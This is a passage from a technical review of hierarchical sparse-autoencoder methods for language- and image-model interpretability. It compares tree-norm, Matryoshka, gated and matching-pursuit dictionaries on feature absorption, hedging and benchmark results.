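Nguyen and colleagues chose to store each child as its difference from its parent because the sparsest description of a cat picture would otherwise be "cat" alone, which is the same shortcut as absorption. In the two-feature example, the child's vector is f1 + f2 and its entry is f2, so the dictionary has no entry for the joint direction.

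To describe an image, the method starts at the root and considers only the children of the entry it has just chosen. It refits all the coefficients after each step. Because a wrong choice near the root would confine all later choices to the wrong branch, the method keeps several partial paths and drops those that reconstruct the image worst.

They compared this with ordinary matching pursuit, which searches the whole dictionary for the entry that best fits what is left to explain. On artificial data with seven levels and three children per node, the path search had higher precision and recall for the concepts on the true path. It also did better than the other interpretable methods on three image collections, including ImageNet, whose hierarchy has 14 levels. It classified ImageNet pictures more accurately when only a few labelled images per class were available.

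Some of this advantage is built in, since the true answer is always a path and the search can only return paths. Nguyen and colleagues also report that the differences between children and their parents are nearly perpendicular to the parents, as Park and colleagues found in language models. However, each parent is computed as the average of its children, so the dot products of these differences with the parent always average zero. The result is therefore weak evidence about CLIP unless the individual differences are also close to perpendicular.

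A greater concern for monitoring is how the method handles concepts with several parents. WordNet allows these, but the method selects only one path, and the evaluation compares it with the closest valid path. A picture of something with two parents can therefore count as correct under either. If the same procedure classified a phishing email under cybercrime but not deception, it would get a perfect score, and a monitor for deception would miss the email. A single path also suits language poorly, because one token's activation vector can combine French text, a dog and a request for help.

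### What an encoder changes

A sparse autoencoder uses an encoder to compute codes instead of solving for each one separately. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that one step of the iterative method, an adjustment followed by a proximal operator, has the form of an autoencoder's encoder. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the autoencoder as an approximate solver that gives up accuracy for speed.

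In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how much this reduces accuracy under a flat L1 penalty. They trained autoencoders on artificial data with known features, then kept the directions fixed and solved for the codes again. In a dictionary of about 3,000 latents, the correlation between recovered and true activations rose from 0.83 to 0.98, and the share of variance explained rose from 66% to 89%. In a dictionary of about 12,000 latents whose directions were mostly wrong, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17.

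Finding better codes under a flat sparsity penalty does not solve the problem of nested concepts. When Choi and colleagues trained dictionaries by optimising the codes separately for each input, the directions became more consistent between training runs, but the concepts became narrower. An ordinary autoencoder for Pythia-160M had one latent for baseball, while theirs had several for topics such as team names, pitching and field positions. Their method also penalises similar directions that fire together, so the L1 penalty may not be the only cause of the narrowing.

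*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tests an encoder between the two extremes. The encoder adds latents in sequence until little of the input remains unexplained. The test data came from a tree of 20 features, and each input contained one or two of them. According to Plascencia, such sequential encoders capture hierarchical structure that flat autoencoders miss. However, the sequential encoders don't use a tree norm.

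If the tree norm were only added to an autoencoder's loss, a child latent could still fire without its parent, because the penalty affects the encoder only through training. Jenatton and colleagues found that ordinary gradient steps on the penalty, without the proximal operator, did not produce exact zeros. An autoencoder's ReLU does produce them, but it acts on each latent separately.

Using the leaves-to-root pass inside the encoder would help, but sparse autoencoders normally require activations to be zero or positive, and Jenatton and colleagues warn that this can break the nesting rule. Under this constraint, the pass first sets negative scores to zero. If the parent's score is −0.2, the child's is 1.5 and λ = 0.5, the parent goes to zero, while the child shrinks to 1.0 in its own group and then to 0.5 in the parent's. The child then fires without its parent, which breaks the rule. An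 absorbing encoder produces scores like these because the parent's row subtracts the child's direction. A gated architecture, such as Cao and colleagues', instead builds the rule into the encoder.

### Use on language

The closest application to language models dates from 2014. Yogatama, Faruqui and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Word Representations with Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, applied the norm to counts of which words appear near each other in 370 million words of news. They used several separate trees of 13 latents each, so the dictionary had several roots. These are the results with 52 latents, with accuracies in per cent except in the first row:

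| Task | Flat L1 | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (correlation with human ratings) | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Grammatical analogies | 11.8 | 24.4 |
| Analogies of meaning | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Sentence completion | 25.1 | 28.9 |

The trees beat the flat penalty on every task, including a fifth task on the sentiment of film reviews. Other kinds of word vectors did better on some tasks, reaching up to 25.3% on analogies of meaning. Binary trees worked less well in preliminary tests, which again shows that the tree's shape matters. But all these tasks measure how useful the word vectors are, and a word vector can be useful even if no parent latent covers all its children's cases. Yogatama and colleagues say their method is several steps away from producing a hierarchy like WordNet's.

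Nobody seems to have published a dictionary trained with the tree norm on a language model's activation vectors. Several recent methods come near it:

- *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) cites tree-structured sparsity as a forerunner of its "structured" autoencoders for language models, but combines ordinary sparsity with a penalty that encourages latents to share a small subspace.
- *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) penalises groups, but the groups are regions of an image and not branches of a tree.
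- *C²R* (2026) aims directly at splitting and absorption with a penalty on spreading one feature over several latents, also without a tree.

Plascencia cites Jenatton and colleagues as the precedent for the nested pairs in the 256-feature experiment, but that experiment trained its autoencoders with an ordinary L1 penalty. So the evidence that the tree norm helps with nested concepts in language models is still theoretical. A first test would need few resources, since measuring Chanin and colleagues' absorption rate for first letters requires only a trained dictionary and a probe.

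## Matryoshka dictionaries

Unlike the tree norm, which requires someone to choose a tree before training, a Matryoshka dictionary needs only an ordering of its latents. The first group of latents must reconstruct the input by itself, and so must each larger set formed by adding the next group. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) proposed the method, which is named after Russian nesting dolls.

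### One error for each prefix

The encoder and decoder are those of a flat dictionary. Only the loss changes, because it adds up a reconstruction error for each of several prefixes of the list of latents:

```
loss = ‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(mₙ)‖²
```

Here x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and mₙ is the full width. The encoder runs once, so a latent has the same activation in every prefix that includes it. Bussmann and colleagues' main dictionary has 65,536 latents, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. It uses BatchTopK to keep the code sparse. Versions with an L1 penalty also add that penalty for each prefix.

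Latent 5 affects all five errors, while latent 60,000 affects only the last. An early latent therefore lowers the loss most if it helps on many inputs without later latents, so training favours general concepts in the early ones.

The earlier example of a parent f1 and a child f2 shows what this does to absorption. Take two latents, with one prefix containing the first latent and another containing both. The two latents together reconstruct every input exactly, with or without absorption, so only the first latent's own squared error differs:

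| Arrangement | Error on f1 | Error on f1 + f2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents, parent first | 0 | 1 |
| Fully absorbed, parent first | 0 | 2 |
| Fully absorbed, joint latent first | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the child concept is present, and a prefix of the dictionary contains the parent's latent but not the child's. A separate parent latent still supplies f1, so the reconstruction misses only f2, whereas an absorbed one is off, so the reconstruction misses both. A flat dictionary's loss has no term for this error, because it measures only the full reconstruction, where the child's latent makes up for the missing parent.

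With an L1 penalty on both prefixes, full absorption still reduces the penalty on f1 + f2 by 1.59λ, but it now adds 1 to the error. Full absorption therefore lowers the loss only if λ is above 0.63, whereas in a flat dictionary any positive λ is enough. A little absorption still lowers the loss at smaller values. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when absorption reduces the activation of the parent's latent by about a tenth.

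The last row of the table shows a problem that the tree norm also had. When the child is present in more than half of the parent's cases, the average error is lower if the joint latent comes first.

### No protection within a group

The extra error arises only if some prefix includes the parent's latent but not the child's. When both are in the same group, every prefix contains both or neither, so training favors absorption as much as it does in a flat dictionary. In the 65,536-latent dictionary, the last group alone has 34,816 latents.

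A latent's group depends on how much the latent reduces reconstruction error, and so partly on how often it fires. A broad but rare concept, as deception may be, could end up in a late group with its subtypes. Choosing new prefix lengths at random for each batch would sometimes put any two latents in different groups. Bussmann and colleagues tried this, and their scores were similar to or slightly worse than those with fixed prefixes. However, their absorption measure uses first letters, which are probably common enough to get latents in an early group anyway.

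### Toy trees and children's stories

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, in a 20-dimensional space. A feature could occur only when its parent did, and each input was the sum of the directions of the features present. They trained a flat dictionary and a Matryoshka dictionary, each with 20 latents and an L1 penalty. For the Matryoshka dictionary, they sampled ten prefixes per batch.

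In the flat dictionary, the latent for a parent feature switched off when a child feature was present. In the Matryoshka dictionary, it stayed on, and each latent's direction closely matched one true feature, with small amounts of others mixed in. The test was favourable because the dictionary had exactly as many latents as the data had features.

They also examined a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. A flat dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a flat dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and another for female names that fired on both. A dictionary can therefore keep both levels, but this example covers only one hand-picked concept.

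### Results on Gemma 2 2B

For a larger test, Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries on 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Average number of latents per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Absorption fell by about 90%, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. At higher L0, replacing the model's activation vectors with reconstructions from either design harmed its predictions about equally. Training took about 50% longer with five prefixes.

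Matryoshka dictionaries also showed less composition. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-dictionaries on the decoder directions of dictionaries with 36,864 latents. The meta-dictionaries explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55% in the BatchTopK directions, so the Matryoshka latents shared less content. On 35 classification tasks covering topics such as professions, sentiment and programming languages, the best single Matryoshka latent outperformed the best single BatchTopK latent at every L0 tested.

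The measures come from the benchmark described in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). Its absorption score follows the looser version of the absorption rate, which has no removal test. The score for a word is the share of the letter's probe direction that comes from latents other than the letter's main ones. If the main latents contribute 6 and the others 2, the score is 0.25. By default, the score includes all non-main latents that contribute positively, so part of it may reflect ordinary overlap between directions. SAEBench scores can't be compared directly with the earlier rates for the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

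### How well the advantage holds up

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs on eight measures. With an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka dictionaries were best on five: absorption, single-latent probing and three tests of whether latents keep different concepts apart. Above an L0 of 200, they were often no longer the best. As width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse in every other design but only slightly worse in Matryoshka dictionaries.

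Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda worked on both papers, and Bussmann and colleagues took their comparison dictionaries from SAEBench, so neither paper is an independent replication of the other. The advantage of Matryoshka dictionaries also disappeared in one of the three separation tests on the smaller model Pythia-160M. On a model trained to play chess, Bussmann and colleagues found no clear difference between designs at low L0 and somewhat worse results for Matryoshka at high L0.

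Two of the three separation tests have since proved unreliable. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as only male professors and female nurses. It then removes the latents most related to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents for one class and checks that only that class's classifier gets worse. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that when the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on. On artificial data, a dictionary made from the true features scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. With ten latents removed, the perturbation score was unrelated to how well a dictionary's directions matched the true ones.

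The evidence for Matryoshka dictionaries now comes mainly from absorption scores and probing. Chanin did not audit the absorption score because it is meant to detect one specific failure, not to measure overall quality. Of the metrics Chanin did audit, probing did best, especially a newer version with 113 datasets.

More support comes from artificial data, where the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activation vectors from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about two thirds of the features arranged in 128 trees. They trained dictionaries of five designs, each with 4,096 latents. Matryoshka dictionaries had the highest F1 scores for detecting the true features and the directions closest to them, despite poor reconstruction. Their performance dropped at low L0, apparently because some latents never fired. No design recovered the features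 perfectly. Each child in these trees has only one parent, as in the original toy experiment, so the benchmark can't show how well the method works for a concept with several parents, such as phishing.

### The inner levels hedge

The first prefix is a narrow dictionary, so it is subject to hedging. Bussmann and colleagues used a first prefix of only 2,048 latents, which is in the range where hedging was worst. Chanin and colleagues therefore describe Matryoshka training as reducing absorption but increasing hedging.

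A small calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how the levels pull against each other. Suppose the parent is alone on 30% of inputs and occurs with the child on 10%. Let the first latent's direction be f1 + ε·f2, with its activation fixed at 1 whenever the parent is present. The second latent can add the rest of the child when the child is there, but nothing can remove the unwanted ε when it isn't. With a weight of β on the first prefix and 1 on the full dictionary, the average error is

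```
β · (0.3ε² + 0.1(1 − ε)²) + 0.3ε²
```

If only the first prefix counted, the best ε would be 0.25. With equal weights it is 0.14, and with β = 0.25 it is 0.06. Reducing the weight of the inner level reduces hedging, but it also reduces the penalty for absorption.

Chanin and colleagues use this trade-off to improve the method. Hedging and absorption change the parent's encoder row in opposite directions, so the right weight β can make them cancel. They tested this on a parent present in 25% of inputs, with three children that each occurred in 15% of those inputs. The dictionary had four latents and one inner level containing only the first. A β of zero led to absorption, while letting the inner level alone determine the first latent led to hedging. At β = 0.25, the dictionary was nearly perfect. Training began from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that this solution is roughly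 stable, but not that training would find it.

A single weight β can't suit every child. When the three children occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, the best β was about 0.17. Even then, the parent's latent mixed in some of the most common child, and the rarest slightly weakened it. Missing a rare child concept is a problem for an overseer because ordinary testing is less likely to reveal the omission.

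### Reweighting on a language model

On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and multiplied the loss weight by a constant at each step inwards. A constant of 1 gives the standard Matryoshka loss, and 0 gives a flat dictionary. With a constant of 0.75, the weights from the innermost level outwards are 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1.

Chanin and colleagues trained ten dictionaries for each multiplier. Scores for splitting, probing and targeted probe perturbation were better at a multiplier of around 0.75 than at either extreme, and absorption stayed low. Spurious correlation removal kept improving at higher multipliers. They could not explain why it disagreed with targeted probe perturbation, which tests nearly the same thing, but the later audit suggests that neither test deserves much weight here. The splitting and probing results still support a moderate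 reweighting.

Bussmann and colleagues had also tried unequal weights and decided against them. Weighting each level by the number of latents it added improved the model's predictions from reconstructions but made absorption worse. With their five standard prefixes, that rule would give the first level a seventeenth of the last level's weight, whereas a multiplier of 0.75 would give it about a third. The two findings are therefore compatible, since mild reweighting can help even if steep reweighting worsens absorption.

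### Nesting sparsity instead of width

Zaigrajew and colleagues use the name Matryoshka for a variant that nests sparsity levels. The dictionary must reconstruct each input from its few strongest latents, and again from a larger number of them. Any latent can be among the strongest, so no fixed group of early latents is set aside for general concepts.

In the following example, nesting by sparsity rewards absorption, whereas nesting by width penalises it. Suppose sparsity nesting allows one active latent at the first level and two at the second. On the input f1 + f2, separate latents for f1 and f2 leave an error of 1 at the first level, because only one of them counts there. A joint latent for f1 + f2 leaves no error at either level.

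### Use in public dictionaries

The largest public collection to use Matryoshka training appears to be Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 19 December. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of up to about a million latents. That width was a concern because Karvonen and colleagues had found that absorption got worse as the flat dictionaries in the first Gemma Scope collection grew to that size.

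The developers' post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, says they used a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption. DeepMind's web page for *Gemma Scope* makes the broader claim that the training helps dictionaries detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws. However, the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), reports no absorption scores and lists whether Matryoshka dictionaries help resolve feature splitting as an open question. It also omits the prefix sizes, so a user can't tell which latents had to reconstruct the input without the others.

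McDougall and colleagues found that in dictionaries for the 1-billion-parameter model, early latents fired much more often than later ones, but not in strict order of frequency. A separate penalty on frequent latents eliminated all those that fired on more than 10% of tokens. A single latent therefore can't cover every case of a concept present on more than 10% of tokens, whatever the prefixes.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also treats the method as incomplete and looks for ways to reduce the remaining redundancy and make the latents' meanings more stable.

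### An order without parents

The Matryoshka loss sorts latents into groups but doesn't link individual latents to each other. If latent 40 stands for animals and latent 50,000 for labradors, nothing in the dictionary connects the two, and latent 41 precedes labradors just as latent 40 does, whatever it stands for. With fixed prefixes, even the order within a group is arbitrary, because swapping two latents in the same group doesn't change the reconstruction error of any prefix.

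Bussmann and colleagues drew trees for the children's-story model, but they computed the links after training, between separate dictionaries of increasing width. To decide whether latent A was the parent of latent B, they took the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations on the tokens where B fired and multiplied it by the ratio of B's highest activation to A's. They drew a link if the result exceeded 0.6. Some latents qualified for several parents, and the display kept only the most similar one. They caution that the trees help find possible absorption but don't fully describe the model's structure.

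## Dictionaries that name each latent's parent

Since June 2025, several groups have built dictionaries that give a narrow latent a specific parent, which a Matryoshka dictionary does not do. Most of these designs use gating, so a "labrador" latent placed under "dog" can fire only if "dog" has fired.

### A small dictionary behind each latent

Muchane and colleagues call their design the H-SAE, for hierarchical sparse autoencoder. Its top level is an ordinary TopK dictionary. Each top latent also has a small dictionary of its own, with 16 or 64 sublatents, which runs only if the top latent is among the k that fire:

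```
x̂ = sum over the k active top latents j of
        z_j · d_j  +  U_j · S_j( V_j · x )
```

Here z_j and d_j are the top latent's activation and direction. The matrix V_j maps the activation vector x into a space of four or eight dimensions. S_j is the small dictionary, which keeps only its strongest sublatent, and U_j maps the result back to the full space.

The design follows the geometry of Park and colleagues, in which a child's vector is its parent's plus a refinement. In the paper's example, "corgi" is "dog" plus "corgi given dog". Suppose the dog direction is (1, 0, 0), corgis add (0, 1, 0) and greyhounds add (0, 0, 1). A corgi then gives the vector (1, 1, 0). The "dog" latent fires and contributes (1, 0, 0). V extracts the last two coordinates, (1, 0), the "corgi" latent in the small dictionary fires, and U maps the result back to (0, 1, 0). The small dictionary is used only when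 "dog" fires.

The loss is the full reconstruction error plus a tenth of the error from reconstructing with the top level alone. Without the second term, a top latent could serve only to switch on its small dictionary. This term works like the reconstruction loss on a prefix of a Matryoshka dictionary.

Gating also saves computation. With 16,384 top latents, k = 32 and Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional vectors, scoring the top level takes about 38 million multiplications. There are 262,144 sublatents in total, but only 32 of the small dictionaries run, adding about 0.6 million multiplications.

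### How well the H-SAE works

Muchane and colleagues trained their dictionaries on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected as the model processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAE reconstructed these vectors much better than a TopK dictionary with the same number of top latents. With 64 sublatents per top latent, it matched a flat dictionary that needed four times the compute.

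That comparison favors the H-SAE. A flat dictionary with k = 32 describes each input with 32 directions, while an H-SAE with the same k can use 64, because each active top latent adds one sublatent. Muchane and colleagues correctly reply that the extra capacity is tightly constrained, but some of the improvement must come from using more directions.

On the first-letter test from SAEBench, the H-SAE had less absorption than the flat dictionary, and its absorption rose more slowly with width. It also had fewer duplicate latents, such as separate ones for a French and an English full stop. To measure duplication, Muchane and colleagues had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. English and French passages shared about 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the flat dictionary, while French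 and Spanish passages shared 5.1 and 4.4. Passages shared more latents in the H-SAE for all six pairs of languages, but only by about 0.6 to 0.9.

The learned families look sensible, but many of them include sublatents that are not kinds of the parent concept. A "marriage" latent has sublatents for marriage, engagement and divorce, but a divorce is not a kind of marriage. A "Bay Area" latent has a sublatent for Stanford, which is a place within the region. The gate requires only that a sublatent fire when its parent does, so a sublatent can also represent a part of the parent concept or something associated with it.

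The small dictionary must also select a sublatent whenever its parent fires, even if none fits. In a test on Gemma's token vectors, the word "Queen" activated a latent for "king" at 0.53, but the sublatent selected with it, for words such as "crown", had an activation of about −0.001. The encoder uses a variant of ReLU that allows slightly negative values. For "Chicago", a latent for US states fired, and its sublatent for Midwestern states was clearly active. So a sublatent's selection is little evidence that its concept is present unless its activation is also large.

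Keeping only one sublatent works for dog breeds, which are mutually exclusive, but less well for deception, since one message can contain both a lie and flattery. The H-SAE can, in a way, handle a concept with two parents, since "phishing" can have one sublatent under deception and another under cybercrime.

### A tree inside one dictionary

The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues has no separate small dictionaries. It divides one dictionary's latents into two or four levels and gives each latent a single parent, which is either a latent at an earlier level or an imaginary root that is always on. The gate is then

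```
a*_i = a_i    if the parent of i is the root
a*_i = a_i    if a*_parent > 0
a*_i = 0      otherwise
```

where a_i is the latent's activation before gating and a*_i its activation afterwards. A latent that is off therefore switches off all its descendants. The main part of the loss is the Matryoshka loss, with a prefix ending at each level.

The earlier example of a parent f1 and a child f2 shows which kind of absorption the gate prevents. (This calculation is not from the paper.) In an absorbing dictionary, the parent's latent is off on the input f1 + f2, and a joint latent reconstructs both features:

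| Arrangement | Latents firing on f1 + f2 | Error on f1 + f2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents, child below the parent | 2 | 0 |
| Absorbed, joint latent below the parent | 0 | 2 |
| Absorbed, joint latent directly below the root | 1 | 0 |

If the joint latent sits below the parent, the closed gate turns it off too, and none of the input is reconstructed. Training would not settle on that arrangement. But a joint latent directly below the root can be active while the parent is off, and it reconstructs the input on its own. The tree norm also allowed this.

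In the four-level Tree SAE, the loophole covers all 1,536 first-level latents. They all sit below the root, so any of them could absorb another, and the Matryoshka loss doesn't prevent absorption between latents in the same group. Latents at the top level of an H-SAE could also absorb one another, because that level is a flat dictionary. Any parent activation above zero satisfies the gate, so the gate can't prevent partial, or soft, absorption, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) still finds in Matryoshka dictionaries.

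### What the gate adds to the loss

Cao and colleagues trained dictionaries with 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, using 500 million tokens. Their Matryoshka dictionaries had the same level sizes as the Tree SAEs and almost the same number of active latents at each level. The main loss was also the same, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the gate and the procedure that assigns parents.

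Both designs clearly beat TopK on absorption and splitting, and they scored about the same as each other. This suggests that the loss accounts for most of the improvement and the gate for little. The Tree SAE's advantage at 6,144 latents disappeared at 49,152. On composition, where latents combine several concepts, it did slightly worse than Matryoshka at the main size.

The Tree SAE reconstructed activation vectors better than either alternative, even though its design forbids some combinations of latents. Gating may help by narrowing what a child latent has to distinguish, though Cao and colleagues did not test this explanation. An ungated "labrador" latent has to distinguish labradors from everything else, whereas a gated one only has to distinguish them from the other inputs on which "dog" fires. In the terms of the work on concept lattices, a gated latent fires only where its own boundary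 and its ancestors' boundaries all allow it.

The cost is that a child inherits its parent's misses, which matters to an overseer who relies on the child as well.

### Finding parents for dead latents

A gated latent learns only from inputs on which its parent fires. If the parent rarely fires, the child may learn nothing and never fire. Cao and colleagues therefore reassign latents that haven't fired for 10 million tokens, which they count as dead. They do this every 3,000 steps early in training and less often later.

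Each possible parent gets a score, which is the total loss over the inputs on which it fired. A high score means that the parent fires often or that the dictionary reconstructs its inputs poorly. The procedure then hands out places for children one at a time, each to the parent whose score would be highest after dividing by its new number of children. Suppose three parents have scores of 12, 5 and 3, and there are four places:

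| Place | Parent A (12) | Parent B (5) | Parent C (3) | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 | 3 | A |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | B |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | A |

Parent A gets three children, B gets one and C gets none. Cao and colleagues prove that this allocation makes the smallest share as large as possible. It also removes a limitation of fixed trees and the H-SAE, which give a concept with two kinds as many children as a concept with fifty.

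However, the procedure does not check whether a latent is related in meaning to its parent. A latent gets a parent because error remains on the inputs where that parent fires, and it can learn anything that occurs in those inputs, even those where the parent fires only weakly. The political latent that appeared to be a child of "time" may have arisen this way.

In one experiment with four levels and an L0 of 32, reassignment brought the share of dead latents almost to zero after 40,000 steps, while a dictionary without it still had 8% dead at one level. Yet Cao and colleagues list a high number of dead latents among their design's limitations. The difference is probably due to an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error. They applied this loss at every level in the experiment but only at the first level in the main dictionaries, which improved reconstruction but left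 more latents dead. They doubt that better reassignment would solve the problem and suggest a softer gate instead.

Halfway through training, the method also moves any remaining dead latents directly below the root, where no gate applies. This makes them useful again, but they no longer have a named parent.

### Does the loss produce real parents?

To count as a parent in the stricter sense of Cao and colleagues, a latent must also help to reconstruct the child's concept. They argue that the gate and the loss together produce such parents. Their proof considers a single child concept with strength 1 and a parent and child latent that both fire on it. If the two directions are perpendicular, the lowest possible errors are:

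| Arrangement | Full reconstruction only | Error summed over both levels |
|---|---|---|
| Parent unrelated, child exact | 0 | 1 |
| Parent and child equally aligned with the concept | 0 | 0.5 |
| Parent exact, child unrelated | 0 | 0 |

A loss on the full reconstruction alone doesn't distinguish the three cases. The two-level loss is highest when the parent is unrelated, as Cao and colleagues intended, but lowest when the parent's latent has come to represent the child's concept, which they acknowledge. The model in their proof contains no other concept, so nothing in it requires the parent to be broad. The proof therefore gives a reason to expect fewer unrelated parents, but not to expect that a parent covers all its kinds.

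On GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from each dictionary and trained a probe for each child. A parent-child pair passed if both latents were among the five best aligned with the child's probe. Far more pairs passed in the Tree SAE than in the TopK, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit dictionaries, although some of its pairs failed. Siblings fired together less than 3% of the time, so they were not copies of each other.

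### A forest without a gate

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) link latents across separate dictionaries in *From Atoms to Trees*. They train four dictionaries at once on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each must reconstruct the input by itself, with about 50 active latents. Every 5,000 steps, they match each latent in the three larger dictionaries to a parent in the next smaller one, choosing the latent with the most similar encoder row. The 20% with the weakest matches get no parent, because some concepts may not belong in a hierarchy.

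Two additions to training pull the linked latents together:

- A penalty measures how far a parent's contribution to the reconstruction is from the sum of its children's contributions.
- At a rate of 5%, training randomly swaps a parent's contribution for that sum and checks whether the reconstruction still works.

Here the children replace their parent, whereas in the H-SAE a child adds detail to it. If "animal" contributes f1 in a small dictionary, "dog" in the next one may contribute f1 + f2, because it has to reconstruct a dog without the smaller dictionary's contribution. The penalty is then nonzero, because the two contributions differ by f2. Its weight is only 0.01, so it pulls them closer without forcing them to match.

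Parent and child latents are often related in meaning. One latent for time has a child for daily timescales and another for longer ones. The daily child has its own children for "today" and "tonight", for "day", and for times of day such as morning and afternoon.

No gate enforces the parent-child links, and Luo and colleagues note that a child can fire without its parent. They compared each parent's firing with the prediction that it fires whenever at least one of its children does. The average number of disagreements was 21.3 with both additions to training, 22.2 without the swapping and 29.7 without the penalty, so the penalty reduced disagreements much more than the swapping did. If these are counts per input, as they seem to be, 21.3 is still a lot when only about 50 latents fire in each dictionary.

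The training reduced absorption in the larger dictionaries even though Luo and colleagues had not designed it for that. They report scores for which higher is better. If these are one minus the usual SAEBench score, as seems likely, the absorption scores were:

| Latents | Linked dictionaries | Separately trained dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| 4,096 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| 8,192 | 0.049 | 0.099 |
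| 16,384 | 0.078 | 0.156 |

At 16,384 latents, absorption halved while explained variance hardly changed (71.0% against 71.2%). The smallest dictionary had almost no absorption to begin with, but dictionaries of that size are prone to hedging. Luo and colleagues point to similar results for Matryoshka dictionaries and suggest that any hierarchy may help. Their results also show that absorption can fall without a gate.

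### Starting from a labelled concept

*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) adapts the H-SAE to image classifiers already trained to recognise a set of labelled concepts. Its HiSAE looks for narrower concepts within each labelled concept, such as apples, and then for narrower ones within those, such as red apples. It can keep several sublatents for each active parent, while the H-SAE keeps one. The design can in principle repeat to any depth, but Hill and colleagues built only two levels below the labels.

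On a synthetic dataset of kitchen scenes, Hill and colleagues used the discovered concepts to train a new classifier and compared its predictions with the true labels. The average ROC-AUC was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for their varieties. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. An earlier method that finds only one level of kinds also scored 0.80 for ingredients, so adding a second level lowered that score little, if at all. These averages include only discovered concepts that matched a known one with a ROC-AUC above 0.7, so they are higher than averages over all discovered concepts would be. Hill and colleagues did not test a language model.

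Unlike the others, this approach has people supply the broadest concept as a label, so its recall doesn't depend on what a dictionary learns. The dictionary only has to find the kinds of that concept, which nobody has listed.

### Choosing latents one at a time

The dictionary in *From Flat to Hierarchical* has no stored tree. It relies on matching pursuit, which replaces the encoder's single pass with a series of choices:

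1. Start with the whole activation vector as the remainder.
2. Choose the latent whose direction has the largest product with the remainder.
3. Add that latent's contribution to the reconstruction and subtract it from the remainder.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, or until little remains.

After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the latent just chosen, much as a refinement is perpendicular to its parent. The next latent therefore has to explain something new. Ideally, the encoder would pick "animal" first and then whatever distinguishes a dog from other animals.

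On artificial data with 20 concepts, the matching-pursuit dictionary recovered the relations both between levels and among siblings, until the siblings became too similar. Eleven of the concepts were at the top of the tree, and three of those had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka dictionary kept the levels apart but made siblings' directions point away from each other more than they should. On four image models, the matching-pursuit dictionary also reconstructed activation vectors better than other designs at the same L0. The paper presents it as a tool for studying hierarchical features, not as a superior architecture.

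The absorption result was the opposite in language models. On GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found matching pursuit significantly worse than TopK on both absorption and splitting, although it had the best reconstruction of all the designs. An online post, *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, which its author calls "not a rigorous analysis", reports the same pattern for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 32,000 latents and an L0 of 85 or 265. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction, the most absorption and the lowest probing scores across more than 140 datasets. It took about a day to train, compared with two hours for an ordinary dictionary.

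The post suggests that a more expressive encoder is better at absorbing, and the two-feature example shows how. Take one latent along f1 and a joint latent along f1 + f2, both with length one:

| Input | Product with f1 latent | Product with joint latent | First choice | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 | 0.71 | f1 latent | none |
| f1 + f2 | 1 | 1.41 | joint latent | none |

The parent's latent never fires when the child is present, and each input needs only one latent. With a ReLU encoder, using the same directions for encoding and decoding prevented absorption in toy models. Matching pursuit also uses the same directions for both, but choosing the joint latent removes f1 from the remainder, so the parent's latent does not fire.

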